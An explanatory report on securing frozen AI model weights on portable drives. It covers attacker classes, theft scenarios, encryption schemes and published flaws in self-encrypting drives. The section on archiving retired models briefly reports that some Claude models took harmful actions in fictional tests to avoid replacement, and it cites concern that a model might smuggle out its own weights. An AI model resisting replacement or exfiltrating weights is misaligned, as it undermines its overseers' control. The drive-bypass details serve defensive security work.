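# Protecting Frozen AI Model Weights on Portable Drives

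## What are frozen model weights, and why would they be on a portable drive?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very long list of numbers, called parameters or, more usually, weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, for example predicting the next word of a text. When training ends, the developer saves the weights to one or more files. The weights are "frozen" once nobody is changing them.

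Such a file can be stored on a portable drive, such as a USB stick, an external disk, a memory card or a tape. Anyone who can read it there and has a powerful enough computer can run the model, and the owner cannot recall a copy. Protecting the drive means keeping the file readable to the owner and unreadable to everyone else. These aims can conflict, because a measure that shuts out a thief may also shut out an owner who has forgotten a password. The main tools are encryption, limits on password attempts, automatic erasure, and hardened cases and chips.

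### How a stored copy differs from a running model

When a company offers a model online, the weights are in the memory of its servers, often spread over many chips. Customers send and receive text but never see the weights. RAND, a US research organisation, observed in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that most uses of a model do not require free access to the full weights, so a company can place an interface between users and the weights that makes copying hard. RAND also observed that customers expect the service to always be online, which limits how far the company can isolate the machines.

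A frozen copy on a drive needs no network, so the owner can unplug it and lock it in a safe, beyond the reach of any remote attacker. But whoever unlocks the drive has direct access to the file, with no interface in between. A computer must load all the weights to run the model normally, so a legitimate user who opens the drive to run it has the whole file at once. This is true even of models that use only some of their weights at a time. The language model described in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.8 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The selection changes from token to token, so the file must contain all 16 billion.

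A frozen copy also doesn't change, so a stolen weights file will run in ten years exactly as it runs today, unlike a stolen customer database, which goes out of date as people move and change phone numbers. If the developer trains the model further, that creates a new file, and the old one still works. An unchanging file also has some benefit for the owner, who can switch the drive to read-only after the first copy. Some encrypted drives offer this mode as protection against malicious software on an unfamiliar computer.

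### How large the files are

The size of a weights file is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Two bytes per parameter is common. Developers often round the parameters more coarsely to store each in one byte or less, which shrinks the file but loses some accuracy. A model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes 140 gigabytes (GB), and one with a trillion parameters at 1 byte each takes 1 terabyte (TB), or 1,000 GB. In 2024, RAND already put the largest models in the terabyte range.

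Current encrypted USB sticks can hold the smaller of these files. Kingston's IronKey D500S, for example, comes in sizes from 16 to 512 GB, and Kingston rates the largest at a write speed of 250 megabytes per second (MB/s). At that speed, writing 140 GB takes just over nine minutes.

| Parameters | Bytes per parameter | File size | Writing time at 250 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 billion (Instella-MoE) | 2 | 32 GB | about 2 minutes |
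| 70 billion | 1 | 70 GB | under 5 minutes |
| 70 billion | 2 | 140 GB | just over 9 minutes |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1 TB | 67 minutes, over several sticks |
| 1 trillion | 2 | 2 TB | 2 hours 13 minutes, over several sticks |

These are the manufacturer's best figures. The 256 GB version of the same stick writes at 170 MB/s, so the nine-minute copy takes almost fourteen minutes. On an old USB 2.0 port, the rate falls to 20 MB/s and the same copy takes nearly two hours.

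Larger models need a disk. Apricorn, another maker of encrypted storage, sells a 32 TB version of its Aegis Padlock DT FIPS desktop drive for $1,999, according to TechRadar's *'PIN and data remain encrypted at rest'*. It holds about thirty copies of a trillion-parameter model at 1 byte per parameter, at roughly $62 of disk space each. The USB connection carries at most 5 gigabits (625 MB) per second, so transferring one copy takes at least 27 minutes, and longer in practice because a spinning disk is slower than the connection.

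RAND expected the size of frontier models (the most capable of their time) to make theft easier to notice or prevent. This is plausible for theft over a network, since a terabyte leaving a building should stand out. Size offers much less protection against theft by portable drive, because a drive that holds a terabyte fits in a bag and the copying may take about an hour or less.

### What is inside an encrypted drive

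A USB stick stores data in flash memory, which consists of chips that trap electric charge in tiny cells and hold it there without power. A small processor called the controller sits between the flash memory and the USB plug. It handles the computer's requests and keeps track of where each piece of data is. External disks also have a controller, and store data either in flash memory or on spinning magnetic platters. Magnetic tape is slower to search but suits data that people rarely need. Los Alamos National Laboratory, the US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, keeps some of its most sensitive nuclear data on shelves of tapes that a robot fetches and reads.

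Encryption uses a secret number, called a key, to turn readable data into what looks like random noise. Without the key, nobody can turn the noise back into data. The Kingston and Apricorn drives both use AES, the most widely used encryption method, with 256-bit keys. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, a 78-digit number, which is far too many to try.

A password is the word, phrase or PIN that a person enters to unlock the key. Because people have to remember their passwords, most are far easier to guess than any key, and much of the design of an encrypted drive is meant to compensate for this weakness. Users of the D500S type a password on the computer, while users of the Apricorn disk enter a PIN on a keypad built into the case, so the computer never receives the PIN. An owner can also encrypt the weights with ordinary software before copying them, which works with any drive, including the cheapest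 USB stick, and with a reel of tape.

### Why anyone would carry weights by hand

People use portable drives to move model weights where there is no network, or where the owner of the weights does not trust it. Most models never need to be moved this way, because developers transfer weights between their own servers over fast internal networks, and most customers use a model through the internet without holding a copy.

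The best-documented case is OpenAI's delivery of o3, one of its reasoning models, to Los Alamos. In May 2025, company representatives arrived there with armed guards and carried the model's weights in locked metal briefcases, as Joshua Keating reported in April 2026 in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The weights were for Venado, a supercomputer with no connection to the wider internet. By late August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) had announced that o3 was running on Venado on a classified network, for use by researchers from all three US nuclear weapons laboratories. OpenAI was both moving the weights to an isolated network and delivering them to a customer's own site. Keating does not describe the storage devices or how OpenAI had encrypted them.

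A company may also need portable drives to move weights internally if it isolates the computers that hold them. Some security proposals would cap the amount of data that can leave the most protected computers by cable, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires encrypted physical media for any transfer above that cap.

Backup is a more ordinary reason. An intruder who gets into a company's network can delete or scramble every copy the network reaches, including online backups, but not a copy on a drive in a safe. When weights cost millions to produce, it is worth keeping at least one copy offline. Makers of encrypted drives have a commercial interest in this argument, but it is sound.

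### Archives of retired models

Developers regularly withdraw old models from service, and until recently the public knew little about what happened to the weights afterwards. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to keep model weights for at least as long as the company exists. The promise covers every model it has publicly released and every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on.

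Anthropic gave several reasons for the promise. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In tests with fictional scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced, and the company hoped that a less final form of retirement would lower this risk. Its most speculative reason was that models might have interests that matter morally. The promise was also cheap to make, because a stored file occupies only disk or tape. Each model served to the public occupies expensive chips, so the cost of serving models grows roughly in line with their number.

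Anthropic has since both narrowed and extended its promise. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's models should behave, repeats the promise with an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights. It also commits Anthropic to looking for a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist. Claude Opus 3 has stayed available to paying users since its retirement in January 2026, though Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not extend this access to other models. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* still included the preservation commitment and listed six models retired between February and August. Requests to those six now fail, but under the commitment their weights remain in storage.

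The commitment doesn't require portable drives, and Anthropic may well keep the files on servers. But offline storage suits an archive that nobody uses from day to day. Kingston's warranty on the D500S lasts five years, so an owner who wants to keep weights for decades has to plan to move them to new drives several times, and to still have the password each time.

The essay *On model weight preservation* argues that keeping a model's weights could be reckless if the model is so dangerous that its developer has to shut it down in a hurry. It warns that an outsider might steal the weights, or that the model itself or a related one might smuggle them out. Anthropic's exception for extreme cases may be broad enough to cover this, but the company's only example is a legal one. The objection is weaker for an encrypted drive in a vault than for a copy on a live server, because an AI system cannot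 reach an unplugged disk. It still applies, though, because someone can decrypt the copy as long as it and its key both exist.

### An unusual kind of secret

Organisations have long guarded secrets, but most secrets are small, and many are replaceable. The owner of a stolen password can pick a new one, and a bank can cancel a credit card if someone steals its number. Weights differ from these secrets in several ways, of which size is the most obvious and probably the least important.

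Recreating a model's weights is extremely expensive. RAND cited 2024 estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run a model. The training figures are dated, but the contrast still holds. Reproducing a model requires training data, computing power and expertise, while someone who already has the weights needs only enough computing power to run them and a description of the network's structure. That description is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a skilled person may be able to work it out from the weights file itself.

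A company can close the account of a customer who misuses its online service, but it cannot disable a copy of the weights on someone else's computer. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two: a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Once copies have spread, finding and deleting them all is hopeless. The protection on a drive therefore has to hold for as long as the weights are worth stealing, including against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

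Weights that the developer has made public do not need to be kept secret. Anyone can download Instella-MoE, whose developers released the weights together with the training code, and RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model once it is public. Users of such a copy still need integrity, the assurance that nobody has altered the file. A person with access to the drive could replace the weights with a version that behaves normally in most situations and badly in a few, and the change would be very hard to detect by talking to the model. The usual defence is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file that changes if even one bit does. The developer publishes the fingerprint, and the user recalculates it and compares the two. The published fingerprint must reach the user by some route other than the drive, because a person who can replace the weights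 can also replace a fingerprint stored beside them. If a company trains an open model further on its own confidential data, the new weights exist nowhere else and need secrecy as well as integrity.

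## Who might take the drive, and what could they do with it?

How well an encrypted drive protects the weights depends on who has it, how long they have it, and whether the owner notices. A commuter who finds the drive on a train will probably recover nothing from it. With the same encrypted data, a spy who copied the drive in a hotel room may also have a laboratory, a recording of the owner typing the password, and years to work on it.

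### What an attacker gains

Attackers who unlock the drive can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. They can also train it further, for example so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The weights may also reveal some of the developer's techniques, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues noted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a RAND study of how to protect the know-how behind AI models.

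A good desktop computer can run a small model, but a model with a trillion parameters needs a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or rented time on one. A thief without access to such a server can still sell the file or publish it online, which can cause a permanent leak.

Attackers who cannot unlock the drive can still do some harm. If it holds the only copy of the weights, they can demand money for its return, or erase the drive and sell it. They can also keep the encrypted data in case someone later finds a weakness in the drive's design.

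### Lost and stolen drives

The simplest case is that someone loses the drive in a public place. The finder has it for as long as they like, but has no password and usually no special skill. An owner who uses the drive every day will notice the loss within hours, but the loss of an archived drive may go unnoticed for months. RAND cites a 2017 case in which an employee of London's Heathrow Airport dropped a USB stick in the street. It held confidential details of security patrols, camera locations and plans for protecting the Queen, and the finder needed no skill to read them because nobody had encrypted the stick.

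Owners also lose data on drives they throw away, and they don't notice because they believe the data is gone. RAND found multiple examples of companies that disposed of hard drives without properly destroying the data. Archives of old models face this risk every time they move to new drives and have to get rid of the old ones.

An opportunistic thief wants the drive itself and may not know what is on it. The thief keeps the drive indefinitely and may also have the rest of the bag, including a laptop or a note of the password. The owner usually notices the same day. RAND gives the example of a laptop stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The laptop held personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving military personnel. RAND classes both the laptop and the Heathrow stick as extra copies with weaker security than the original. A backup of model weights can easily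 become such a copy if the security team doesn't know it exists.

A finder or thief may also sell the drive to someone more capable. This is more likely if the label shows a company logo or model name, so a plain drive is safer.

In a targeted theft, the attackers know what the drive holds and take it to a laboratory. Specialists there can take as long as they need to open the case, read the memory chips directly and look for ways to make the controller malfunction. The owner will probably notice that the drive is missing but can do little about it, because an offline drive can't receive a command to erase itself, as a stolen phone can when it next connects to a network.

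If the attackers can get the encrypted data out without going through the controller, they can try passwords on a copy, where the drive cannot enforce any limit on attempts. This is called offline guessing.

### Copying, border searches and swaps

A more careful attacker takes the drive for minutes or hours, copies it and puts it back. The owner may never find out, and the attacker keeps the copy for good. How long the copying takes depends on the type of encryption. If the owner encrypted the file with ordinary software, any computer can copy the encrypted data from the drive, and 1 TB takes about half an hour over a fast connection. A drive with built-in encryption normally releases nothing while it is locked, so the attacker has to open the case, which takes longer and may leave marks.

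Hotel rooms are an obvious place to copy a drive. According to RAND, capable attackers, including states, already have ways to reach devices that travellers leave in their rooms. They may also hide a camera there to record the password, which they can then use on the copy. RAND cites news reports that someone was thought to have copied the contents of a laptop belonging to Carlos Gutierrez, then US Secretary of Commerce, during a visit to China in late 2007. Changing the password afterwards protects only the drive, because the old password still opens the copy.

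At a border, the owner sees an official take the drive but may not see what the official does with it. The official may have it for a few minutes or much longer, and may also demand the password. RAND observed that states often use airport security inspections as a pretext for getting into travellers' devices. In one of its examples, US border officials detained Sidd Bikkannavar, an employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, when he returned from Chile and pressured him into letting them search his NASA phone. A courier who does not know the password cannot reveal it, but officials may still keep the drive.

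Some attackers want the owner to keep using the drive. They may alter it and return it, or swap it for one that looks identical. A swap takes only a moment of access. The owner will not notice either change unless they check a seal, a serial number or the contents. The substitute or altered drive might contain altered weights, or record the password when the owner types it. To use the password, the attackers also need the encrypted data, which they already have if they swapped the drive.

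An altered drive can also carry malware to the computer that reads it, which is a particular concern when that computer has no network connection. RAND cites a study in which the security company ESET identified 17 malware families that used USB devices to get into isolated networks over 15 years. ESET suspected state involvement in all of them.

### People who can unlock the drive

An insider who knows the password can open the drive and has a legitimate reason to use it. This access lasts as long as the job does, or longer if the insider makes a copy. The owner is unlikely to notice a theft, because it begins with the same steps as ordinary work. Encryption and attempt limits do not stop someone who already has the password. Requiring two people to unlock the drive is more useful, as is restricting what the computer that reads it can do.

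RAND's 2024 list of attacks had no separate entry for employees who carry storage devices out of a secure area. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues included one in 2026, covering both accidents and deliberate theft. The experts at their workshop also considered recruiting, deceiving and pressuring employees the most serious type of threat. They were discussing know-how, which an employee can carry out in their head or give away in conversation. The finding applies less directly to weights because nobody can memorise a terabyte of them, but a portable drive makes them much easier to carry out.

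Coercion can turn an honest owner into an insider. The attackers have the drive and pressure the person who can open it, with anything from a few minutes of violence to months of blackmail. The victim knows what is happening but may be too frightened to tell the company. RAND describes how attackers can create leverage by persuading someone to break a small rule and then threatening to report them unless they cooperate.

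A drive that erases itself after too many wrong passwords gives little protection against coercion. The victim could enter wrong passwords on purpose, but this might provoke violence, and it achieves nothing if the attackers have already made a copy. Requiring more than one person to unlock the drive is safer. In secret sharing, for example, the owner splits the key into shares held by different people, and a set number of them must combine their shares to rebuild it. This protects the victim from threats only if the attackers know about the arrangement and believe it.

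### RAND's five classes of attacker

Attackers also differ in money and skill. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* divides them into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and its security levels SL1 to SL5 describe the protection needed against each class.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
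| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state support | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with methods years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

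The figures for OC3 describe outside groups. An insider has far less money and expertise but already has access. RAND put both in OC3 because defending against them costs about the same. It also estimated that each of the leading states can carry out more than 100 OC4 attacks a year.

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, meaning ways to get closer to the weights, and scored how feasible each one is for each class. A score of 1 means that a single attempt has up to a 20% chance of success. The bands then rise in steps of 20 percentage points, so that a score of 5 means more than 80%. These are the scores for the attacks most relevant to drives:

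| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding extra copies with weaker security | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Reaching devices in other locations, such as homes and hotels | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Guessing or cracking passwords | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Planting portable devices for staff to plug in | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bribery or extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Breaking hardware protection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

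Breaking hardware protection is the hardest of these attacks for every attacker class from OC3 up. By these scores, a criminal group that steals a drive with a well-protected chip would have a better chance of getting in by bribing the person who knows the password than by attacking the chip.

### How far to trust the scores

The scores are expert opinion, not measurements. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies and six government security specialists. It asked them for estimates, showed them the provisional results and then held workshops to debate them. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the estimates they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores show roughly where the middle of opinion lay and are not averages. RAND disregarded opinions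 that known cases contradicted.

The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking. They disagreed much more about physical attacks, the recruitment of insiders, and what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do, and those estimates matter most for a portable drive.

Comparing the rows of the table can also be misleading. For most attacks, RAND assumed the victim was an average technology company with only basic security. For attacks on a specific defence, such as hardware protection, it assumed the victim had that defence. The low scores in the last row are therefore for attacks on a protected device, while the higher scores for bribery are for a company that may have done little to prevent it. RAND's examples of protected devices include smartcards and specialised modules for storing keys, and a cheap encrypted USB stick may be much easier to break than these.

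RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so the scores don't give the chance that someone steals them. Taking an encrypted drive from a hotel room could count even if nobody ever opened it. Each score refers to one attempt by the most capable attackers in the class. At OC4, one attempt to break hardware protection has a 20% to 40% chance of succeeding. If five such attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be between 67% and 92%. They might well not be independent, because a method that works on one drive usually works on others of the same model.

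The scores date from 2024, and RAND warned that password cracking in particular could change very quickly. It also thought its estimates were more likely to be too low than too high, because many of the most advanced attacks never become public.

### What thieves have taken so far

Criminals already steal AI equipment on the road. CargoNet, which tracks freight crime, recorded 677 thefts in the United States and Canada in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California*. That was 26% fewer than a year earlier, but estimated losses more than doubled, from $135.7 million to $304.6 million. These figures cover all kinds of cargo, including metals and food. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* reports that an NBC investigation put losses of data-centre equipment alone at over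 $100 million since June 2026. The stolen goods included servers, memory and drives.

In two of the thefts, drivers disabled the security cars escorting the shipments, ramming one from behind and spinning the other off the road. The trucks drove on and disappeared, and investigators believe the truck drivers were involved. Most thieves use fraud instead of force. Land Line's *Theft by deception continues to drive high-value losses*, which draws on freight-security industry figures, reported that 92% of thefts of high-value technology shipments involved deception, such as posing as a legitimate haulier.

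Thieves reportedly take the equipment to resell it, not for its data. A CargoNet manager quoted in FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet releases Q2 cargo theft report to highlight rising financial losses* said organised theft now follows "value, demand, and resale opportunity". US export controls have made the equipment especially valuable abroad. Tom's Hardware reported that one Nvidia server costs about $550,000 in the United States but sells for more than $1.1 million in China. Investigators suspect that much of the stolen equipment leaves the country, but IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* noted that the destinations of individual shipments are not publicly known.

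These thefts show that organised groups can find out what a truck is carrying, and that an escort does not always stop them. They are not evidence that anyone is looking for weights on drives, and new equipment on its way to a data centre would not normally contain any. A company that sent weights by ordinary freight would still face the same groups. OpenAI itself delivered its weights to Los Alamos, which avoided some of this risk.

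### The record on stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence on AI risks, says that no confirmed public case of weight theft was known as of December 2025. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models do not contradict this, because in both cases the file apparently got out through someone who had received it with permission. That makes them closer to the insider case than to theft by an outsider.

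Attackers have since gained unauthorised access to weights in at least one confirmed case, though over a network and not from a portable drive. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for other businesses, was hacked twice in October 2026. In November it confirmed that the attackers had accessed some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights, as 林 (2026) reported in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news article. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* refers to "partially created" models. It is unclear how useful these would be to a thief, because a copy saved partway through training would run properly but a file with parts missing would not.

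Weights may not have been the main target here either. 林 linked the attack to a type of crime in which hackers resell stolen access to language models. The company's first statement had reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets, so the full extent of the damage became known only later.

The lack of confirmed thefts from drives is modestly reassuring about criminals, because a thief who published or openly sold the weights of a leading model would attract attention. It is much less reassuring about states, which would have good reason to keep the weights to themselves. If someone copied a drive in a hotel room and put it back, the owner would have nothing to report. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

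### Which protection each case tests

The attacker classes in this table are rough estimates based on RAND's definitions and scores.

| Case | Weakest attacker likely to manage it | Protection it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in public | OC1 | Encryption, and a second copy of the weights elsewhere |
| Opportunistic theft | OC1 | Encryption, a limit on password attempts, and a second copy elsewhere |
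| Targeted theft with a laboratory | OC3 for an ordinary drive, OC4 for a hardened one | Tamper-resistant chips, and a password strong enough to survive offline guessing |
| Secret copying and return | OC3 | A password strong enough to survive offline guessing, and seals that show whether someone opened the case |
| Border search | OC4 | Keeping the password or key away from the person who carries the drive |
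| Insider who knows the password | OC3 | Requiring two people to unlock the drive, and restrictions on the computer that reads it |
| Coercion of the owner | OC3 | Secret sharing with people in other places |
| Substitution or alteration | OC3 | Seals and serial numbers, and a fingerprint of the file that reaches the user separately |

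## How does encryption make a stolen drive unreadable?

Encryption protects a stolen drive only if the thief cannot find the key or work it out. When encrypted drives have failed to protect data, it has usually been because they stored the key insecurely or did not tie the key to the owner's password, and the encryption method is rarely the weak point.

### From password to weights

An encrypted drive normally uses two keys. The data key is a long random number that encrypts the weights. Nobody could remember it, so the drive has to store it, but a thief could read it if it were stored unencrypted. The drive therefore encrypts the data key with the wrapping key, which it calculates from the password each time the drive is unlocked and never stores.

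The datAshur Pro 3.0, a USB stick with a keypad, works this way. According to iStorage's *datAshur Pro 3.0 Non-Proprietary Security Policy*, unlocking the stick involves these steps:

1. The owner enters a PIN of 7 to 15 digits on the keypad.
2. A security chip combines the PIN with a salt, which is a random number stored on the stick, and runs both through a slow calculation called PBKDF2. The result is the wrapping key.
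3. The chip uses the wrapping key to decrypt the data key. A wrong PIN produces a wrong wrapping key, so a built-in check fails and the stick stays locked.
4. The chip erases the wrapping key. A second chip, which has had no power until now, uses the data key to decrypt the weights as the computer reads them.

The salt, which isn't secret, ensures that two owners who choose the same PIN get different wrapping keys. When the stick locks again, it erases the data key from its working memory, leaving only the encrypted copy.

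Software encryption uses the same chain, but the computer does the calculations and stores the encrypted data key next to the encrypted weights.

A thief who read every memory cell on such a drive would find scrambled weights, a scrambled data key and a salt. Guessing the data key is hopeless, but the thief could guess the PIN, run each guess through PBKDF2 and check whether the result decrypts the data key. A seven-digit PIN has only ten million possibilities, so the protection is no stronger than the PIN unless something slows or stops the guessing.

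### Changing the password without touching the weights

The password protects only the data key, so the owner can change the password without re-encrypting the weights. The drive decrypts the data key with the old password, calculates a new wrapping key from the new password, and uses it to encrypt the same data key again. This rewrites perhaps a hundred bytes and leaves the 140 GB of weights unchanged. If the password encrypted the weights directly, the drive would have to rewrite the whole file, and a power cut halfway through could leave part of the file encrypted with the old password and part with the new one.

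Two people can also have separate passwords for the same drive. The datAshur has one PIN for the user and another for an administrator, each with its own salt and its own encrypted copy of the data key.

Changing the password doesn't change the data key, so the old password still opens any earlier copy of the drive. If the data key leaks, a new password won't protect the data, and the owner has to generate a new data key and re-encrypt everything.

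### How XTS encrypts a whole drive

AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time. Used on its own, it would turn identical blocks into identical scrambled blocks, so a long run of zeros in a file would show up as a repeating pattern. A mode of operation is a rule for applying AES to longer data without this problem. Whole-drive encryption commonly uses a mode called XTS, which makes the result depend on where each block is:

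C = E₁(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T, where T = E₂(s) ⊗ αʲ

P is the original block and C is the encrypted one. E₁ and E₂ are AES with two different keys, so XTS with AES-256 needs two 256-bit keys. The number s identifies the sector, which is typically 512 or 4,096 bytes long, and j is the block's position within it. The symbol ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit, and ⊗ αʲ is a fixed multiplication that gives every block in the sector a different T.

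XTS suits a drive well because the encrypted data takes up exactly as much space as the original, and the drive can decrypt any sector without reading the others. But keeping the data the same size leaves no room for a check value. *Self-encrypting deception* (Meijer and van Gastel, 2019) explains that XTS keeps data confidential but does not authenticate it. If someone alters an encrypted block, the drive decrypts it to 16 random bytes and reports no error. A fault in the memory chips can have the same effect.

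A program may well load weights altered in this way, because any pattern of bits can pass for a weight. The effect depends on the number format. Many models use bfloat16, which takes two bytes per weight, so one scrambled block changes eight weights. Most real weights are smaller than 1, but over 40% of bfloat16 bit patterns represent either a number larger than a million or no ordinary number at all. There is therefore about a 99% chance that at least one of the eight new values is wildly wrong, and the model would probably produce nonsense. With one-byte integers, a scrambled block changes sixteen weights, but every bit pattern falls within the normal range. Sixteen random weights among a trillion would probably make no visible difference, and an attacker could scramble many more to make the model slightly worse.

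An attacker without the key cannot choose the new values, but can put back an older encrypted block from the same position. Meijer and van Gastel did this with the settings of a Samsung T5, a portable solid-state drive. They compared the encrypted settings from before and after they set a password, then unlocked the drive by restoring the one 16-byte block that seemed to record whether it was locked. An attacker has fewer chances to do this with frozen weights, because there is an older block to restore only if the owner has overwritten one version of a file with another.

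### How GCM encrypts a file

Authenticated encryption detects changes to encrypted data. AES-GCM, a common form for files, uses AES to generate a stream of random-looking bytes and combines them with the file to encrypt it. It also calculates a 16-byte tag from the encrypted data and the key. When the owner decrypts the file, the software recalculates the tag and rejects the file if the tags differ. Someone without the key has practically no chance of producing a valid tag for altered data.

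GCM can encrypt just under 64 GiB (68.7 GB) in one message, so larger weight files must be split. It generates the stream by encrypting a counter that has only 32 bits. After about 4.3 billion blocks of 16 bytes, the counter would start again and the stream would repeat. An attacker could then combine two encrypted stretches so that the stream cancelled out, which would reveal a great deal about both. A 140 GB file therefore needs at least three messages, and a 1 TB file needs at least 15.

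Each part needs its own nonce, a number that the software uses only once with a given key. Reusing a nonce repeats the stream and can let an attacker forge tags. Each part also needs an authenticated label giving its position and the total number of parts, or an attacker could rearrange the parts or leave some out.

Much smaller parts are more practical. Software should not use decrypted data until it has checked the tag, which requires reading the whole part, so a 64 GiB part would occupy 64 GiB of memory until the check finished. Dividing 140 GB into parts of 1 MiB (about a million bytes) produces about 133,500 tags, which add only about 2 MB.

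File encryption also lets the owner keep the readable weights off the disk. The documentation for OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running models, recommends storing a model encrypted and decrypting it into temporary memory just before use. OpenVINO does not provide the encryption, so the owner needs other software, such as OpenSSL. Whole-drive encryption hides the file's name and size, but file encryption usually leaves both visible, and a thief can estimate the model's parameter count from the size.

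An owner should encrypt the weights before copying them to the drive, whichever method they use. Flash memory wears out with repeated writing, so the drive's controller spreads the writing over many cells, which is called wear levelling. If the owner copies unencrypted weights to the drive and then encrypts them there, some unencrypted data may remain in cells that the computer can no longer reach but a laboratory can.

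### Detecting a changed or swapped file

A valid GCM tag proves only that someone with the data key made the file. An insider with the key can alter the weights and calculate new tags. A cryptographic hash, the short fingerprint described earlier, reveals the change if the owner stores it where the insider can't alter it. Checking the hash means reading the whole file, which takes just under four minutes for 140 GB at the full speed of a 5-gigabit USB connection.

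Keeping two hashes is useful. An archivist can use a hash of the encrypted file to check a backup without the key. The final user can use a hash of the original weights to confirm that nothing changed at any stage, including encryption.

A digital signature removes the need to send each file's hash separately. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signature can be stored on the drive with the weights, because a thief who changes the file cannot sign the new version. The user still needs to get the public key by another route, but only once for all the developer's files.

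An attacker could still swap the file for an older one with a genuine signature, perhaps a version the developer withdrew as unsafe. To prevent this, the developer can sign the model's name and version number together with the hash, and the user can check that both match the model they expected.

| Check | Alteration without the data key | Alteration with the data key | Swap for an older genuine version |
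|---|---|---|---|
| XTS alone | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| GCM tags | Detected | Not detected | Detected only if the older file used a different key |
| Hash kept separately | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Signature | Detected | Detected | Detected only if the user checks a signed version number |

### Encryption by the computer or by the drive

Either the computer or the drive can encrypt the data. Microsoft's BitLocker, which is built into Windows, and VeraCrypt normally encrypt data on the computer before it reaches the drive. VeraCrypt is free and open source, so outside experts can study how it handles its keys. Both programs leave the encrypted data open to copying and offline guessing.

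Built-in encryption makes it harder to copy the encrypted data and guess the password. A drive with a keypad works even on computers where the owner can't install software, possibly including those on an isolated network. But the owner has to trust a design that few outsiders have examined.

Meijer and van Gastel rejected manufacturers' argument that a drive is also safer because its key never enters the computer's memory. Software that unlocks a drive usually keeps a secret in memory so that it can unlock the drive again after the computer sleeps, and the drive's own controller is rarely built to resist attack. Their first point doesn't apply to keypad drives, because the computer never receives the PIN. They also found that drive encryption was no longer faster than encryption on the computer, since modern processors have special instructions for AES.

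Neither approach helps much if attackers secretly add a device that records what the owner types. The two should protect a drive equally well if it is switched off when stolen and the owner knows it was stolen. Meijer and van Gastel tested whether they do.

### The self-encrypting drive study

The researchers examined nine models of solid-state drive from three manufacturers that together sold roughly 60% of such drives between 2014 and 2018. Seven were internal drives and two were portable. They studied the firmware, the software inside the drive, to see how it handled passwords and keys.

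| Drives | Type | Verdict | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crucial MX100 and MX200 | Internal | Compromised | The password did not protect the data key |
| Crucial MX300 | Internal | Compromised | Spare copies of a key had a blank password |
| SanDisk X600 | Internal | Probably compromised | A similar spare copy existed in most configurations |
| Samsung 840 EVO and 850 EVO | Internal | Depends on the settings | The password did not protect the data key in one mode |
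| Samsung 950 PRO | Internal | Probably safe | The same flaw, in a mode that few owners would use |
| Samsung T3 and T5 | Portable | Compromised | The password did not protect the data key |

None of these failures involved breaking AES. In the MX100, the firmware calculated a hash of the password and compared it with a stored value. If they matched, the drive unlocked, but the data key did not depend on the password. The researchers altered the check in the drive's memory so that it always succeeded, and the drive then unlocked with any password. They did the same with the T3. They did not carry out a full attack on the T5, but their experiment with its settings confirmed that it had the same flaw.

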